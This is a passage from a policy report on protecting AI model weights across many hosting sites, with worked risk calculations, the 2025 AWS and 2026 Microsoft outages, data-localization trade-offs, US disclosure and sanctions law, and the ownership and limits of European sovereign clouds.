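3. **Checking and release of the key.** The lab checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the record matches the software it approved. This remote check is called attestation. If both are correct, the lab sends the key that unlocks the weights, encrypted so that only the protected part of that server can open it.
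4. **Protected memory.** The server decrypts the weights inside the protected area. The processor encrypts whatever it stores in the main memory, so an administrator who copies that memory gets only scrambled data. On Nvidia's H100, the weights are unencrypted in the AI chip's own memory, and the hardware blocks the rest of the machine from reading them.

The provider can still switch the server off, but its staff should no longer be able to read the weights or secretly replace the software. Attestation confirms only which software is running, so an approved program will pass even if it has a flaw that leaks weights. Thiergart and colleagues also warn about attacks that extract the weights by combining several permitted operations, which current chips have no mechanism to prevent.

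### Its cost and its limits on AI chips

In mid-2024 RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next major step for protecting weights, but RAND judged it not yet ready for production. It appears to slow inference only slightly. In a 2024 benchmark of the H100 by Jianwei Zhu and colleagues, some of whom worked at a company that sells confidential computing, it slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7 per cent, and large models hardly at all. Most of the delay came from encrypting data as it moved between the main processor and the AI chip. The benchmark did not test training across thousands of chips, which exchange far more data.

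Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also encrypt the links between AI chips. But they depend on the main processor's protected area to isolate memory and verify code, so compromising that processor can expose the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to enforce these protections themselves. They caution that such features take years to develop, so labs would have to press chipmakers for them now.

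Physical attacks are the other large gap. In the autumn of 2025, academic teams published several attacks that used cheap devices placed between a server's processor and its memory. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham defeated protections from Intel and AMD with a device that cost about $50. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted signing keys from newer Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing under $1,000. An attacker with such a key can forge the signed evidence and make an unprotected machine look safe. The same team showed that stolen keys could also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips.

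Intel, AMD and Nvidia exclude physical attacks of this kind from the protection they promise, and in 2026 Thiergart and colleagues listed that exclusion as an open gap. An attacker needs time alone with the machine, which a technician at the provider might have but a remote hacker does not.

Forged evidence could also let an attacker steal the weights without access to the site where they are supposed to be. The attacker could extract a key from a server bought for the purpose, use it to make an insecure machine appear secure, and ask the lab to send the weights there. A lab can reduce this risk by accepting evidence only from chips that it has registered in advance at known sites. It then has to trust whoever guards those chips, though confidential computing was supposed to make some of that trust unnecessary.

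Attestation is weakest when the operator is the attacker and has a state's resources. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 methods for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use. Fifteen had some commercial technology behind them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model.

### How the number of copies changes the risk

Suppose that each site holding the weights has a 1 per cent chance of losing them in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that one site keeps them safe is 0.99. The chance that n sites all do is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one loss is

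1 − 0.99ⁿ.

With three sites this comes to about 3 per cent, and with twenty to about 18 per cent. Over five years the figures grow to 14 and 63 per cent. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true risk at a site, but the calculation shows which assumptions matter.

| Assumption | Three sites | Twenty sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk at each site, independent | 3% | 18% |
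| Half of each site's risk comes from a flaw that all the sites share | 2% | 10% |
| 1% at each site, plus a 10% risk at the lab itself | 13% | 26% |
| 0.2% at each site | 0.6% | 4% |
| 0.1% at each site | 0.3% | 2% |
| Three sites at 1%, the other seventeen at 3% | 3% | 42% |

Real sites often run the same software on the same chips, so their risks are not independent. If one flaw opens them all, the losses happen together, and the chance of at least one loss is lower than the formula for independent sites gives. For twenty sites, each with a 1 per cent annual risk, that chance can range from 1 per cent, if they always fail together, to 20 per cent, if no two ever fail in the same year. The independent estimate of 18 per cent is therefore close to the worst case. Shared flaws still badly damage secrecy, because a thief who can open every site needs to open only one to steal the weights.

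The simple formula also leaves out the attacker's choices. A state that wants the model can study all twenty sites, pick the weakest and apply what it learns from a failed attempt to the next one. Averages are misleading here, because adding a single site with a 5 per cent risk to three sites at 1 per cent raises the total risk from 3 to nearly 8 per cent.

Some of the risk doesn't depend on the number of sites, because a thief may get the weights from the lab's own staff or offices. If that risk is large, extra sites raise the total risk by a smaller proportion, although in the table they still double it.

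### Serving a model from many national clouds

Data localization is a bigger security problem for AI than it was for most earlier cloud services. A bank can keep French customers' records in France and German customers' records in Germany, so each site holds only part of the data. But a site that runs Claude needs the whole model. If twenty countries each require local inference, a thief could try to steal the same weights in any of them.

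A ministry that sends its documents to a local data centre may be safer from foreign orders to disclose them, particularly if it also keeps the encryption keys outside the provider's control. But the lab then has another copy of the model weights to protect, more people near the machines and another government with power over the site. If the model could help someone build a weapon, its theft could also endanger people in countries that had no part in the decision to host it there.

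A national cloud can be at least as secure as a hyperscaler. For twenty sites to have the same 3 per cent overall yearly risk as the original three, each would need a yearly risk of about 0.15 per cent, roughly a seventh of the risk at each original site. A few governments might manage that. Anthropic already provides special versions of Claude on AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a security clearance and has to work from an accredited network. Such a site adds another copy of the weights, but that copy is probably much better protected than one in an ordinary commercial region.

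Hardware protection could make many sites acceptable if it removed most of the risk at each one. If it cut the yearly risk per site from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, twenty protected sites would have a total yearly risk of about 4 per cent, close to the 3 per cent for three unprotected sites. This assumes that the protection holds, which the physical attacks of 2025 make doubtful where the operator or the host government is the main threat. A weakness in one chip design would also affect every site that uses it.

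A lab can also vary where it offers each model. In February 2026 Anthropic required ASL-3 protection for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 but not for the less capable Haiku 4.5. A lab with such tiers could place smaller models in many national clouds and keep its most capable ones at a few highly secure sites. Countries that insist on local processing would then get weaker models or wait longer for the best ones. Open-weight models avoid this conflict between security and local processing because published weights don't need protection from theft, but anyone can misuse them.

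## The Amazon outage of October 2025 and the cost of keeping computing in one place

Keeping a model at fewer sites makes its weights easier to protect but its service easier to interrupt. If everything a customer uses is in one region, the customer has no backup when that region fails. Amazon's long account of the AWS failure on 20 October 2025 shows in unusual detail how this happens.

### How an empty address record disabled a region

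The failure began in DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many of AWS's own services depend on. It happened in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) calls AWS's most popular region.

Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), where they look up a name and get back the addresses of machines that can answer. A service of this size has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, so AWS updates them automatically. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly creates new lists of addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply them. Each copy runs in a separate availability zone so that updates continue if a zone fails.

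That night, two of the Enactors interfered with each other. The first was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main record, the second Enactor had installed a much newer list. The first Enactor overwrote this with its old one. The second then ran a routine clean-up of very old lists, which deleted the one the first had just installed. This left the record empty, and none of the Enactors could repair it. Running more than one Enactor was a precaution against failure, but it also made this collision possible.

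Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the record after just over two and a half hours. The disruption lasted fourteen and a half hours because the first failure set off others.

EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, failed next. Its management software has to check in with every physical server every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to re-establish contact with a huge number of servers at once, and many attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers needed three hours to clear the backlog. New virtual machines then started without working network connections, because the network settings were also backlogged. As a result, the load balancers, which spread traffic across machines and remove any that seem broken, removed some healthy ones too, until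 engineers turned off the automatic removal.

Virtual machines that were already running kept working throughout. Customers had trouble when they needed to start a new machine, sign in, or use a service that relied on DynamoDB. The affected services included Lambda, which runs short programs on demand, and Amazon Connect, a call-centre service on which some callers got a busy tone. *AWS Outage Cripples the Internet* (Tomas, 2025) names Snapchat and Roblox among the outside services that went down.

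Amazon did not name any AI services in its account of the outage, but the account does not list everything affected, so the damage to AI is hard to judge. EKS, which Anthropic uses to manage very large clusters on AWS, was one of the services that had trouble starting new work. A training run in the region could have continued on its existing machines, but the lab might have had to wait hours to replace one that broke. A public AI application would have been more exposed because it needs databases, sign-in and other services besides the model.

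### How much a second region helps

If a region is down 0.1 per cent of the time, a customer there loses about 8.8 hours of service a year. If the customer also keeps a working copy in a second region that is down equally often but fails independently, it loses service only when both regions are down at once. That is one millionth of the time (0.001 × 0.001), or about 32 seconds a year.

Regions of the same provider are rarely this independent. If both rely on a shared control system that is down 0.02 per cent of the time, that system alone causes 1.75 hours of downtime a year. That is a fifth of either region's downtime, but almost all of the downtime that remains when the customer uses both. The switch to the second region can also fail.

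| Arrangement | Expected downtime a year |
|---|---|
| One region | 8.8 hours |
| Two independent regions | 32 seconds |
| Two regions with a shared control system that is down 0.02% of the time | 1.75 hours |
| Two independent regions, but one switch in ten fails | 53 minutes |

AWS's regions were mostly independent during the October 2025 outage. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, although updates to and from Virginia were delayed. But some customers had trouble signing in to regions that were working normally. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, could not use one common type of AWS login to run queries in any region, because a defect made Redshift rely on the identity system in Virginia. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users because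 it was receiving bad account data.

In mid-2026, AWS listed 18 reports on its most serious failures since 2011, and 11 of them had Northern Virginia or "US East" in the title. A fault there affects more customers and so is more likely to count as serious, which means the count does not prove that the region is less reliable. It does show the risk of putting so much in one place. Many customers also depend on the region without having chosen it, because a company whose software they use runs there.

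### When a country has only one region

A data localization rule can prevent a customer from using a second cloud region. Google Cloud's *Service Health* page listed 13 regions in 11 European countries in October 2026. Only Germany and Italy had more than one, so a customer that had to keep its data in Britain, France or Spain could not have used a second Google region.

Google's only cloud region in Britain had a serious failure on 20 October 2026. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, reports that a fault in an underground cable cut main power to one of the three zones in London. The emergency generators did not start because their control system misread the situation. EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud's London Region* (2026) reports that the incident lasted nearly eight hours, though Haranas gives about six. Banks, courts, hospitals and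 Royal Mail had problems.

Google Cloud's notice, *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026), suggested that customers try moving their work to another zone or region. Many evidently tried another zone, and *Google Cloud* (2026), from the German trade site speicherguide.de, reports that overloaded fallback zones prolonged the disruption. Customers free to use Google's regions in Belgium or the Netherlands could move their work there instead if they had prepared for it.

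A country with one region per provider can still ask its ministries to use two providers. This protects them from a software fault at one company, which could also affect that company's other regions. But both providers may use the same power grid, and a flood or a war could affect both. For example, InfoQ reported in *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) that, after the drone strikes of March 2026, AWS could not restore data that customers had kept only in its Bahrain region.

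Spare capacity is also more expensive in a system with few sites. For the system to survive the loss of any one site, the others must have room for its work. With two equal sites, each has to stay half empty, so the owner needs twice the capacity it uses. With three sites, the owner needs 1.5 times the capacity it uses, and with ten, 1.11 times. A group of countries that back each other up can therefore get the same protection for much less money than countries that each build their own.

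### Ten separate clouds or one shared one

Separate clouds need more capacity even when nothing breaks, because each has to prepare for its own busiest moments. Imagine ten national clouds. Average demand in each is 100 units of computing, with a standard deviation of 30, a measure of how far demand typically strays from the average. Each keeps two standard deviations in reserve, which covers demand about 98 per cent of the time if demand follows a bell curve. Together they need

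10 × (100 + 2 × 30) = 1,600 units.

If the ten countries share one cloud and their demands vary independently, a busy day in one country often coincides with a quiet day in another. The standard deviation of the total is then 30 × √10, or about 95, instead of 300. The shared cloud needs

10 × 100 + 2 × 95 = 1,190 units,

which is about a quarter less.

The saving shrinks when demand rises everywhere at once, for example after the release of a popular new model. If the correlation between any two countries' demand is 0.5, the shared cloud needs about 1,445 units. If all ten countries always peak together, sharing saves nothing and the cloud needs the full 1,600 units.

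AI makes the extra capacity much more expensive. If a unit is 100 AI chips that rent for $3 an hour, the 410 additional units in the first example cost about $1.1 billion a year. When chips are scarce, the ten clouds may be unable to buy them at any reasonable price. If only 1,190 units exist and the ten countries split them equally, each has 119 and will run short about a quarter of the time. One country's users would then have to wait while chips in a neighboring country were idle. Brackett warns more generally that localization limits a provider's ability to add capacity quickly and spread work across regions.

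Inference is well suited to sharing across sites because each request is small and independent, and any site that has the model can answer it. Demand also follows the working day, so chips in Europe that are mostly idle at three in the morning could serve users in Japan, though responses would be slightly slower. A localization rule forbids this if the prompts contain data that must stay in the country. A cloud restricted in this way could instead use its quiet hours for work that can wait, such as processing an archive of documents, which would recover some of the capacity lost to separation.

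A large training run gains less from shared reserves because its demand hardly varies. It keeps the same chips busy day and night for weeks. If ten labs each need exactly 100 units for a whole season, they need 1,000 in total whether they share a cloud or not. Splitting capacity among separate clouds causes a different problem for training, because a run needs its chips close together. A run that needs 300 units won't fit in any of ten clouds with 160 each, even though they have 1,600 in total. But a lab can usually train in another country, so localization is a bigger problem for inference.

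### Detecting attacks across borders

Accidents such as software bugs and cooling problems caused most of the major outages of 2026, according to Haranas. Localization can also make deliberate attacks harder to detect and stop. *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization* (Swire and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) examines how a complete ban on moving personal data out of a country affects a company's defences.

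The problem arises because security teams constantly use personal data. Under EU law, this can include an internet address, a device number or a record of an employee's account activity. Security software looks for unusual patterns in such records. If an intruder steals a password in Spain and uses it to enter the same company's systems in India, each office may see only one odd login, while a team with both sets of records would see an attack. Rules that limit sending personal data across borders can keep the team from combining those records, but they don't stop the intruder.

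Responding to the attack becomes harder too. Many companies pass security work between offices around the world so that someone is always awake, and send difficult cases to a few specialists. A strict rule bars specialists abroad from looking at the records that would show how the intruder got in. A company can get around one country's rule by moving its whole security team there, a result that Swire and Kennedy-Mayo call the "black hole effect". This stops working once a second country has a similar rule, because neither country's data can go to the other. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo cite a count of 144 localization measures in at least 62 countries by 2021, roughly double the number in 2017.

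Swire and Kennedy-Mayo went through ISO 27002, a widely used international list of security controls, and concluded that localization would harm 13 of the 14 relevant ones. The exception was the physical protection of buildings. This count shows that the problem is broad but not how serious it is, because a slightly harmed control counts as much as a badly harmed one. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo did not measure whether companies under strict rules suffer more breaches. A companion paper, *Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures* (Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues, 2024), examined the methods of attackers and defenders, again by analysis rather than by comparing companies. Swire advises a law firm and directs research at the Cross-Border Data Forum.

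More importantly, Swire and Kennedy-Mayo set aside surveillance by governments, which is one of the main reasons that countries adopt such rules. A government could agree with all their findings and still accept weaker detection to keep its records away from a foreign intelligence service. It could also narrow the rule by exempting security logs and encrypted backups, or by adopting a "soft" rule that requires a copy of the data in the country but lets other copies leave. The soft rule would avoid most of the problems they describe.

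AI strengthens both the case for combining records across countries and the case against it. Automated defences learn what normal activity looks like, and they learn less if each country's records are kept separate. Separate logs also make it harder for a lab to catch someone misusing its model through many accounts in several countries. But those logs contain people's conversations with the model, which may be more sensitive than a list of logins.

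### When separation limits the damage

Microsoft's outage on 12 November 2026 is good evidence for keeping systems separate. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a hidden defect in the servers through which users reach Exchange Online, its email service. Maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft had moved extra traffic from Teams onto the same servers, and North American traffic was at its peak. Under this load, some servers stopped responding. The service automatically moved their traffic to the remaining servers, which increased the load on those.

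Endicott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* that a system meant to contain such failures did not work. Spiker (2026) reports in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* that, at the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the servers in a key gateway had stopped responding, and that users in 74 countries and territories reported problems within about an hour. Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot was among the services that failed. Haranas lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the affected customers.

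A national cloud with its own gateway might well have kept working that day, because it would not have received the overflow from North America. Pooling saves capacity in normal times, but here it let a local overload spread worldwide. If ten separate clouds each run short 2 per cent of the time, independently, there is about a 20 per cent chance at any moment that at least one is short, but the rest keep working. A shared cloud runs short much less often, but each shortage affects all its users.

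Separating clouds helps less if they run the same software. Microsoft began installing the faulty update in July, and it worked worldwide for more than three months before the failure. A national cloud that waited a few weeks before accepting updates would still have installed the defect. To avoid the failure, it would have needed different software or a load that never triggered the fault.

The AWS outage shows that separating systems can contain a failure even when the divisions do not follow national borders. AWS later switched off the faulty DNS automation in all its regions, which suggests that every region had the same defect, yet the boundaries between regions kept most of the damage in Virginia. AWS drew those boundaries for engineering reasons, and customers could still move work across them. The company also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once,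 so that an automatic reaction spreads more slowly. Such limits let a provider keep some of the savings from pooling while containing failures. However, customers cannot easily check whether the limits work, and Microsoft's customers found out only during its outage that its limits did not.

### Ukraine's and Estonia's data abroad

Sovereignty sometimes requires a state to put its systems in another country. *European Cloud Adoption for National Security* (Jarnecki, 2025), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, describes how Russian forces have seized and attacked Ukrainian data centres since 2022. Ukraine had moved government registers and services to clouds at home and abroad, and its digital minister at the time credited the move with keeping government services running. One of these services is Diia, an app that citizens use to show identity documents, pay taxes and, since the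 invasion, buy war bonds. It had 19.8 million users by the end of 2023.

AWS funded Jarnecki's study, and the conclusion suits a company that sells cloud services. The Ukrainian case is still persuasive, because the threat was real and a strict localization rule would have left the records exposed to it. It is weaker evidence for governments that fear the US government will order companies to cut them off, because Ukraine relied partly on American companies, including Microsoft, that wanted to help it.

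Estonia deals with more of this risk by keeping copies of its most important databases in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, under an agreement between the two countries. Large cyberattacks in 2007 had shown how much Estonia depended on its digital services, and officials remembered how hard it had been to restore people's property after the Soviet occupation. If an enemy occupied the country, a government in exile could use the copies, together with digital identity cards and online voting, to keep functioning for about five years, according to an interviewee involved in the project. Jarnecki considers the data embassy closer to a government's own server room than to a commercial cloud, so Estonia depends on Luxembourg's goodwill but much less on a cloud company's.

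The data embassy stores backups. It does not run live services and would not take over automatically if the main data centres in Estonia failed. Estonia changed its rules in 2024 and wants to use public clouds abroad to fill this gap, though it needs further legal changes. An equivalent for AI would be harder to arrange than storage for copies of a population register, because a ministry that relies on an AI model would need chips abroad to be available on the day of the emergency.

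## American cloud companies' sovereign clouds in Europe

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell European governments "sovereign clouds", services designed to limit American control, including the companies' own. Jarnecki found no single definition of the term in the EU or NATO. Officials told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, that a February 2026 circular from the prime minister defines digital sovereignty as a nation's ability to act on its own in strategic fields by controlling its dependence on non-European companies, from hardware to hosting. A cloud that runs on American software cannot fully meet that standard. Whether it is good enough depends on what the US government can order a company to do and whether the company could obey.

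### What the CLOUD Act allows

The CLOUD Act of 2018 ended a dispute over data that Microsoft stored on a server in Ireland. American prosecutors had a warrant for the data in a drugs investigation, but Microsoft refused to produce it, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the law did not reach data abroad. Congress then changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court. Under the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, a provider must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The legal test therefore changed from where the data is stored to whether the provider controls it, as Swire (2020) explains in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control*.

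The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) lists several conditions that prosecutors still have to meet. An American court must have jurisdiction over the company. This is easiest to show if the company is in the United States, but a foreign company that actively seeks American customers may also be subject to jurisdiction. The company must offer communications, storage or processing services to the public. To get the content of an account, prosecutors need a warrant from an independual judge, who must find probable cause that someone committed a specific crime and that the account contains evidence of it. The warrant cannot authorise bulk collection. Prosecutors can get some other records, such as the name on an account, under a lower standard.

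The account holder does not have to be American. If a foreign law forbids the disclosure, the provider can object, and the court weighs the interests of both countries. The department advises prosecutors to ask a business customer for its own data first, where practical. A judge can bar the provider from telling the customer about an order, usually for up to a year.

The department is right that this power is not unusual, although it uses the power and so has a reason to present it as modest. More than 60 countries have joined a convention on cybercrime that requires them to have a similar power, and the department names France, Spain and Britain among the states that claim authority over data stored abroad. In 2023 the EU adopted rules that let one member state's authorities order a provider to produce evidence wherever it is stored. The American power matters more in practice because American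 companies hold so much of Europe's data.

AI gives these companies more data to disclose. A public AI service processes data for its customers, so it would seem to fit the definition of a provider. If so, the company running it could be required to disclose the drafts and questions an official types into a chatbot, just as it could be for the official's email.

### Section 702 and its lapse

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a much looser test, because it serves intelligence agencies rather than criminal investigators. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write rules for choosing targets, and a special court approves the rules for up to a year. The agencies can then direct providers to help collect the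 communications of foreigners outside the United States without a court order for each person.

A target doesn't have to be suspected of wrongdoing. Foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that relates to American foreign policy, so an official in a European ministry could easily qualify as a target. The agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year under the section, as McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*.

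The definition of a provider already covered companies that store or process data for the public. Congress widened it in 2024 to include other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except for places such as hotels and restaurants. According to a speech in the Congressional Record (2024), the change followed a ruling that the government could not compel a data centre to comply.

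Where data is stored may matter somewhat more under section 702 than under the CLOUD Act. The Congressional Research Service describes section 702 as collection from communications systems inside the United States, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers data that an American company stores only in Europe.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it has continued because existing court orders remain valid. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the orders expire on 17 March 2027. Until then, the court can hold a provider in contempt for refusing to help, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

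If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a separate order for each target and have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This would help the staff of an ordinary European company a good deal, but it would help a ministry much less, since a foreign government is a foreign power by definition. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the section before the new Congress meets, while Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose renewal without major reforms. Their best-known demand is that agencies get a warrant before using Americans' details to search the collected data, which would do little for Europeans.

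### A disclosure that has not happened and an account that closed

Microsoft gave the best-known account of the disclosure risk at a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) summoned two of Microsoft's French executives, Anton Carniaux and Pierre Lagarde, to appear on 10 June 2025. heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that the senators asked Carniaux whether he could promise that data from UGAP, which buys for schools, town halls and other public bodies, would never go to the American authorities without French consent. He answered under oath, "No, I cannot guarantee" that, in the translation by All About Industries.

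He added that Microsoft would have to obey a valid order, but that none had affected a European company or public body since the company began publishing reports on such requests in 2013, according to ActuIA. In May 2026 Corine de Bilbao, the head of Microsoft France, swore to an inquiry of the lower house that the company had never disclosed a French public customer's data to any foreign authority, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026).

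Carniaux's answer caused an outcry, though it followed directly from the 2018 CLOUD Act. The two statements are compatible, because a company can truthfully say that something has never happened and still be unable to prevent it. They are weaker evidence about intelligence orders, which are classified and which a French subsidiary's managers might not know about. Jarnecki, in his study funded by AWS, thinks the risk from the CLOUD Act is often overstated and worries more about dependence on the providers.

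The US government's power to interrupt service comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, not from the CLOUD Act, which does not allow it to shut down an account. Under the 1977 law, a president can forbid Americans and American companies to do business with a named person or organisation, and no judge has to approve the order first.

President Trump used this power against the International Criminal Court in February 2025, imposing sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged that a sanctioned official had been disconnected but denied that it had stopped serving the court. It is unclear from public accounts whether Microsoft closed Khan's account or the court did so to protect its other services. The court later decided to replace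 Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

To reassure governments, Microsoft promised in April 2025 to contest any order to suspend its European cloud, and later wrote this promise into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also keeps backup copies of its code in Switzerland and has arranged for European partners to continue its services if it loses in court. *Europe wants more than promises from American tech* (Lascano Tribin, 2026), a commentary from the public relations firm Edelman, cites this as a useful example of a company explaining its limits. The promise is worth having, but lawsuits take time, and a sanctions order normally applies while the case continues.

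### SecNumCloud and the stalled EU scheme

France tries to deal with both risks through SecNumCloud, a certificate from its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. Much of it covers ordinary security, such as access control and incident handling. Since 2022 it has also covered exposure to foreign law. A provider must have its headquarters in the EU and must store and administer customers' data there. A single non-European shareholder may hold at most 24 per cent of the provider, and all non-European shareholders together at most 39 per cent. If the provider uses a foreign supplier's technology, it must be able to keep operating the service itself.

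Since 2021, French policy has directed the state's sensitive data to certified clouds. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud told the lower house in May 2026 that his company could never qualify because its nationality and capital are American. Google therefore supplied its technology to a French company that could qualify.

Brackett's objection that nationality rules encourage elaborate corporate structures is partly valid here. But SecNumCloud also changes who operates the machines, which matters a lot when the risk is that a government will give the owner an order.

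The EU has failed to agree on similar rules. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, drafted a common cloud certificate in 2020 so that providers would not need a different one in each country. France, supported by Italy and Spain, wanted the highest level to require a European headquarters and immunity from foreign law. The Netherlands, Ireland and several Nordic and Baltic states objected that this would exclude the American companies that many of their agencies and firms relied on. They also saw it as industrial policy presented as security policy.

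A 2024 draft left out the sovereignty rules. This satisfied the critics but angered France and a group of European companies including Airbus, Orange and OVHcloud. Neither version gained enough support, and the scheme stalled. The Commission has since proposed graded assurance levels for public-sector clouds in a separate law.

This disagreement was always going to be hard to settle with a single certificate. Engineers can test whether a provider encrypts its disks, but governments must make a political judgement about whether an order from the US government is a serious threat, and those that rely on American troops may judge it differently from France.

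### Who owns and runs the clouds

Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026 and plans to invest €7.8 billion there by 2040. It has its own accounts, billing and identity system, separate from the rest of AWS. In two other ventures, French-controlled companies run the American software. Thales, a defence company whose largest shareholder is the French state, controls S3NS, which runs Google's software. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's software.

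Microsoft also sells its own sovereign services. One adds controls to its ordinary European regions, and another runs on the customer's own machines and can work without an outside connection.

| | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | S3NS | Bleu | Microsoft's own offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Amazon, through German companies | Thales controls it; Google has an observer's seat with no vote | Orange and Capgemini | Microsoft; the customer controls the machines in the disconnected version |
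| Staff | Amazon employees living in the EU | S3NS | Bleu | Microsoft, with staff in Europe supervising access; the customer's staff in the disconnected version |
| Encryption keys | Customer can control them | Out of Google's hands | Out of Microsoft's hands | Customer can keep them in its own hardware |
| Software updates | From Amazon; European staff can get a copy of the code | From Google, after checks by S3NS | From Microsoft | From Microsoft |
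| If the American company cuts the connection | Amazon designed it to keep running | Keeps running, without new software | Keeps running, without new software | Only the disconnected version is sure to keep running |

S3NS obtained its SecNumCloud certificate in December 2025. In May 2026 Geraud de Lescazes called S3NS's service the only certified one comparable to a hyperscaler's, which suggests that Bleu had not yet qualified.

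Customers can reduce some of the risks of American ownership by keeping their encryption keys outside the provider. The cloud encrypts each file with a data key, then encrypts that data key with a master key held in a secure device that belongs to the customer or a company it trusts. Whenever a program needs the file, the device must decrypt the data key. If the customer refuses to allow this, the provider can hand over only encrypted data, and the CLOUD Act creates no new power to make it decrypt anything.

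Under this arrangement, customers lose access to their own files if their device fails, and each request takes a little longer. Files must also be readable while a program is using them, which is a serious limit for AI because a model needs the plain text of a prompt to answer it. Confidential computing can shield that text from the provider during processing, but not from every physical attack.

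### Four ways a sovereign cloud could fail

If an American court ordered Amazon to produce a French agency's files stored in Brandenburg, Amazon would clearly be within the court's jurisdiction, so the case would depend on whether it controls data that its German subsidiary holds. The Justice Department treats control as a question of fact. Amazon's full ownership of the subsidiary suggests that it has control, while the technical barriers between the two companies and the German managers' duty to obey German law suggest that it doesn't. If the agency holds its own encryption keys, the answer matters much less for stored files.

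The same order would achieve little against Google or Microsoft if the files were at S3NS or Bleu, because neither American company can access them. A prosecutor could try to get the files through the French owners, since American jurisdiction can extend to foreign companies that do business in the United States, as Thales, Orange and Capgemini all do, but this would be slower and less certain. An intelligence agency might prefer to hide a spying function in a software update. S3NS's checks make this harder but cannot rule it out in such a large body of code.

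The designs differ more clearly in how they would respond to an American order to stop service. Most American sanctions do not bind a German company merely because an American company owns it. But they would bind Amazon itself, which could no longer help its German subsidiary. The subsidiary's staff in Brandenburg might be technically able to continue the service while their owner was legally obliged to oppose this. Google and Microsoft cannot switch off S3NS or Bleu, but the French owners could still decide to drop a sanctioned customer to protect their American business, as some European banks have done.

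Microsoft's service in its ordinary regions is the most exposed, because its protection depends on a contractual promise and a court's decision. The disconnected version is the safest, but customers can't rent more machines whenever they need them.

None of these clouds can do without American updates for long. If the updates stopped, the clouds would keep running at first, but they would soon become dangerous to use as newly discovered flaws went unrepaired. A copy of the code would help only if the operator had enough engineers who understood it well enough to fix it, test the result and install it safely. An operator could gain time by disconnecting its most sensitive systems from the internet. AI customers would also stop receiving improvements to the models and to the software that drives the chips.

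A sovereign cloud offers little protection against the theft of an administrator's password. An intruder who logs in as a ministry's administrator can read the ministry's files whether the cloud belongs to Amazon or Thales. CSIS argues that sovereign clouds offer more control but no better technical security, which seems right for this kind of attack. Separating a cloud from the provider's other systems does help when the theft happens at the provider. In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge access to email accounts at about two dozen organisations, including the US State Department. That key would not have worked on a cloud with its own signing keys. But a small operator may have fewer specialists watching for intruders.

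### What AI customers give up

A sovereign cloud usually has fewer services than an ordinary one. Amazon's opened with about 90, compared with more than 200 across AWS. These included Bedrock, its model catalogue. However, a closed model is available in a region only if AWS and the model's developer decide to offer it there, and a developer worried about its model being stolen has a reason to wait.

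Microsoft's ordinary cloud offers more than 11,000 models, including models from OpenAI and the French company Mistral, and open models from Hugging Face. Customers with disconnected machines can use only models that fit on those machines and that Microsoft or the developer agrees to supply. Google also sells a disconnected system, which Geraud de Lescazes said was popular in defence and finance. The system can run Google's Gemini models on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, so disconnected customers are not necessarily limited to old hardware or open-weight models.

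The S3NS certificate covers infrastructure, platforms and containers, but not software as a service (finished applications that customers use online). A French ministry could therefore rent certified machines and run an open-weight model on them, but an AI assistant built into an office suite would need its own certificate. Google told the lower house that S3NS would soon have nearly as many services as a hyperscaler, including AI.

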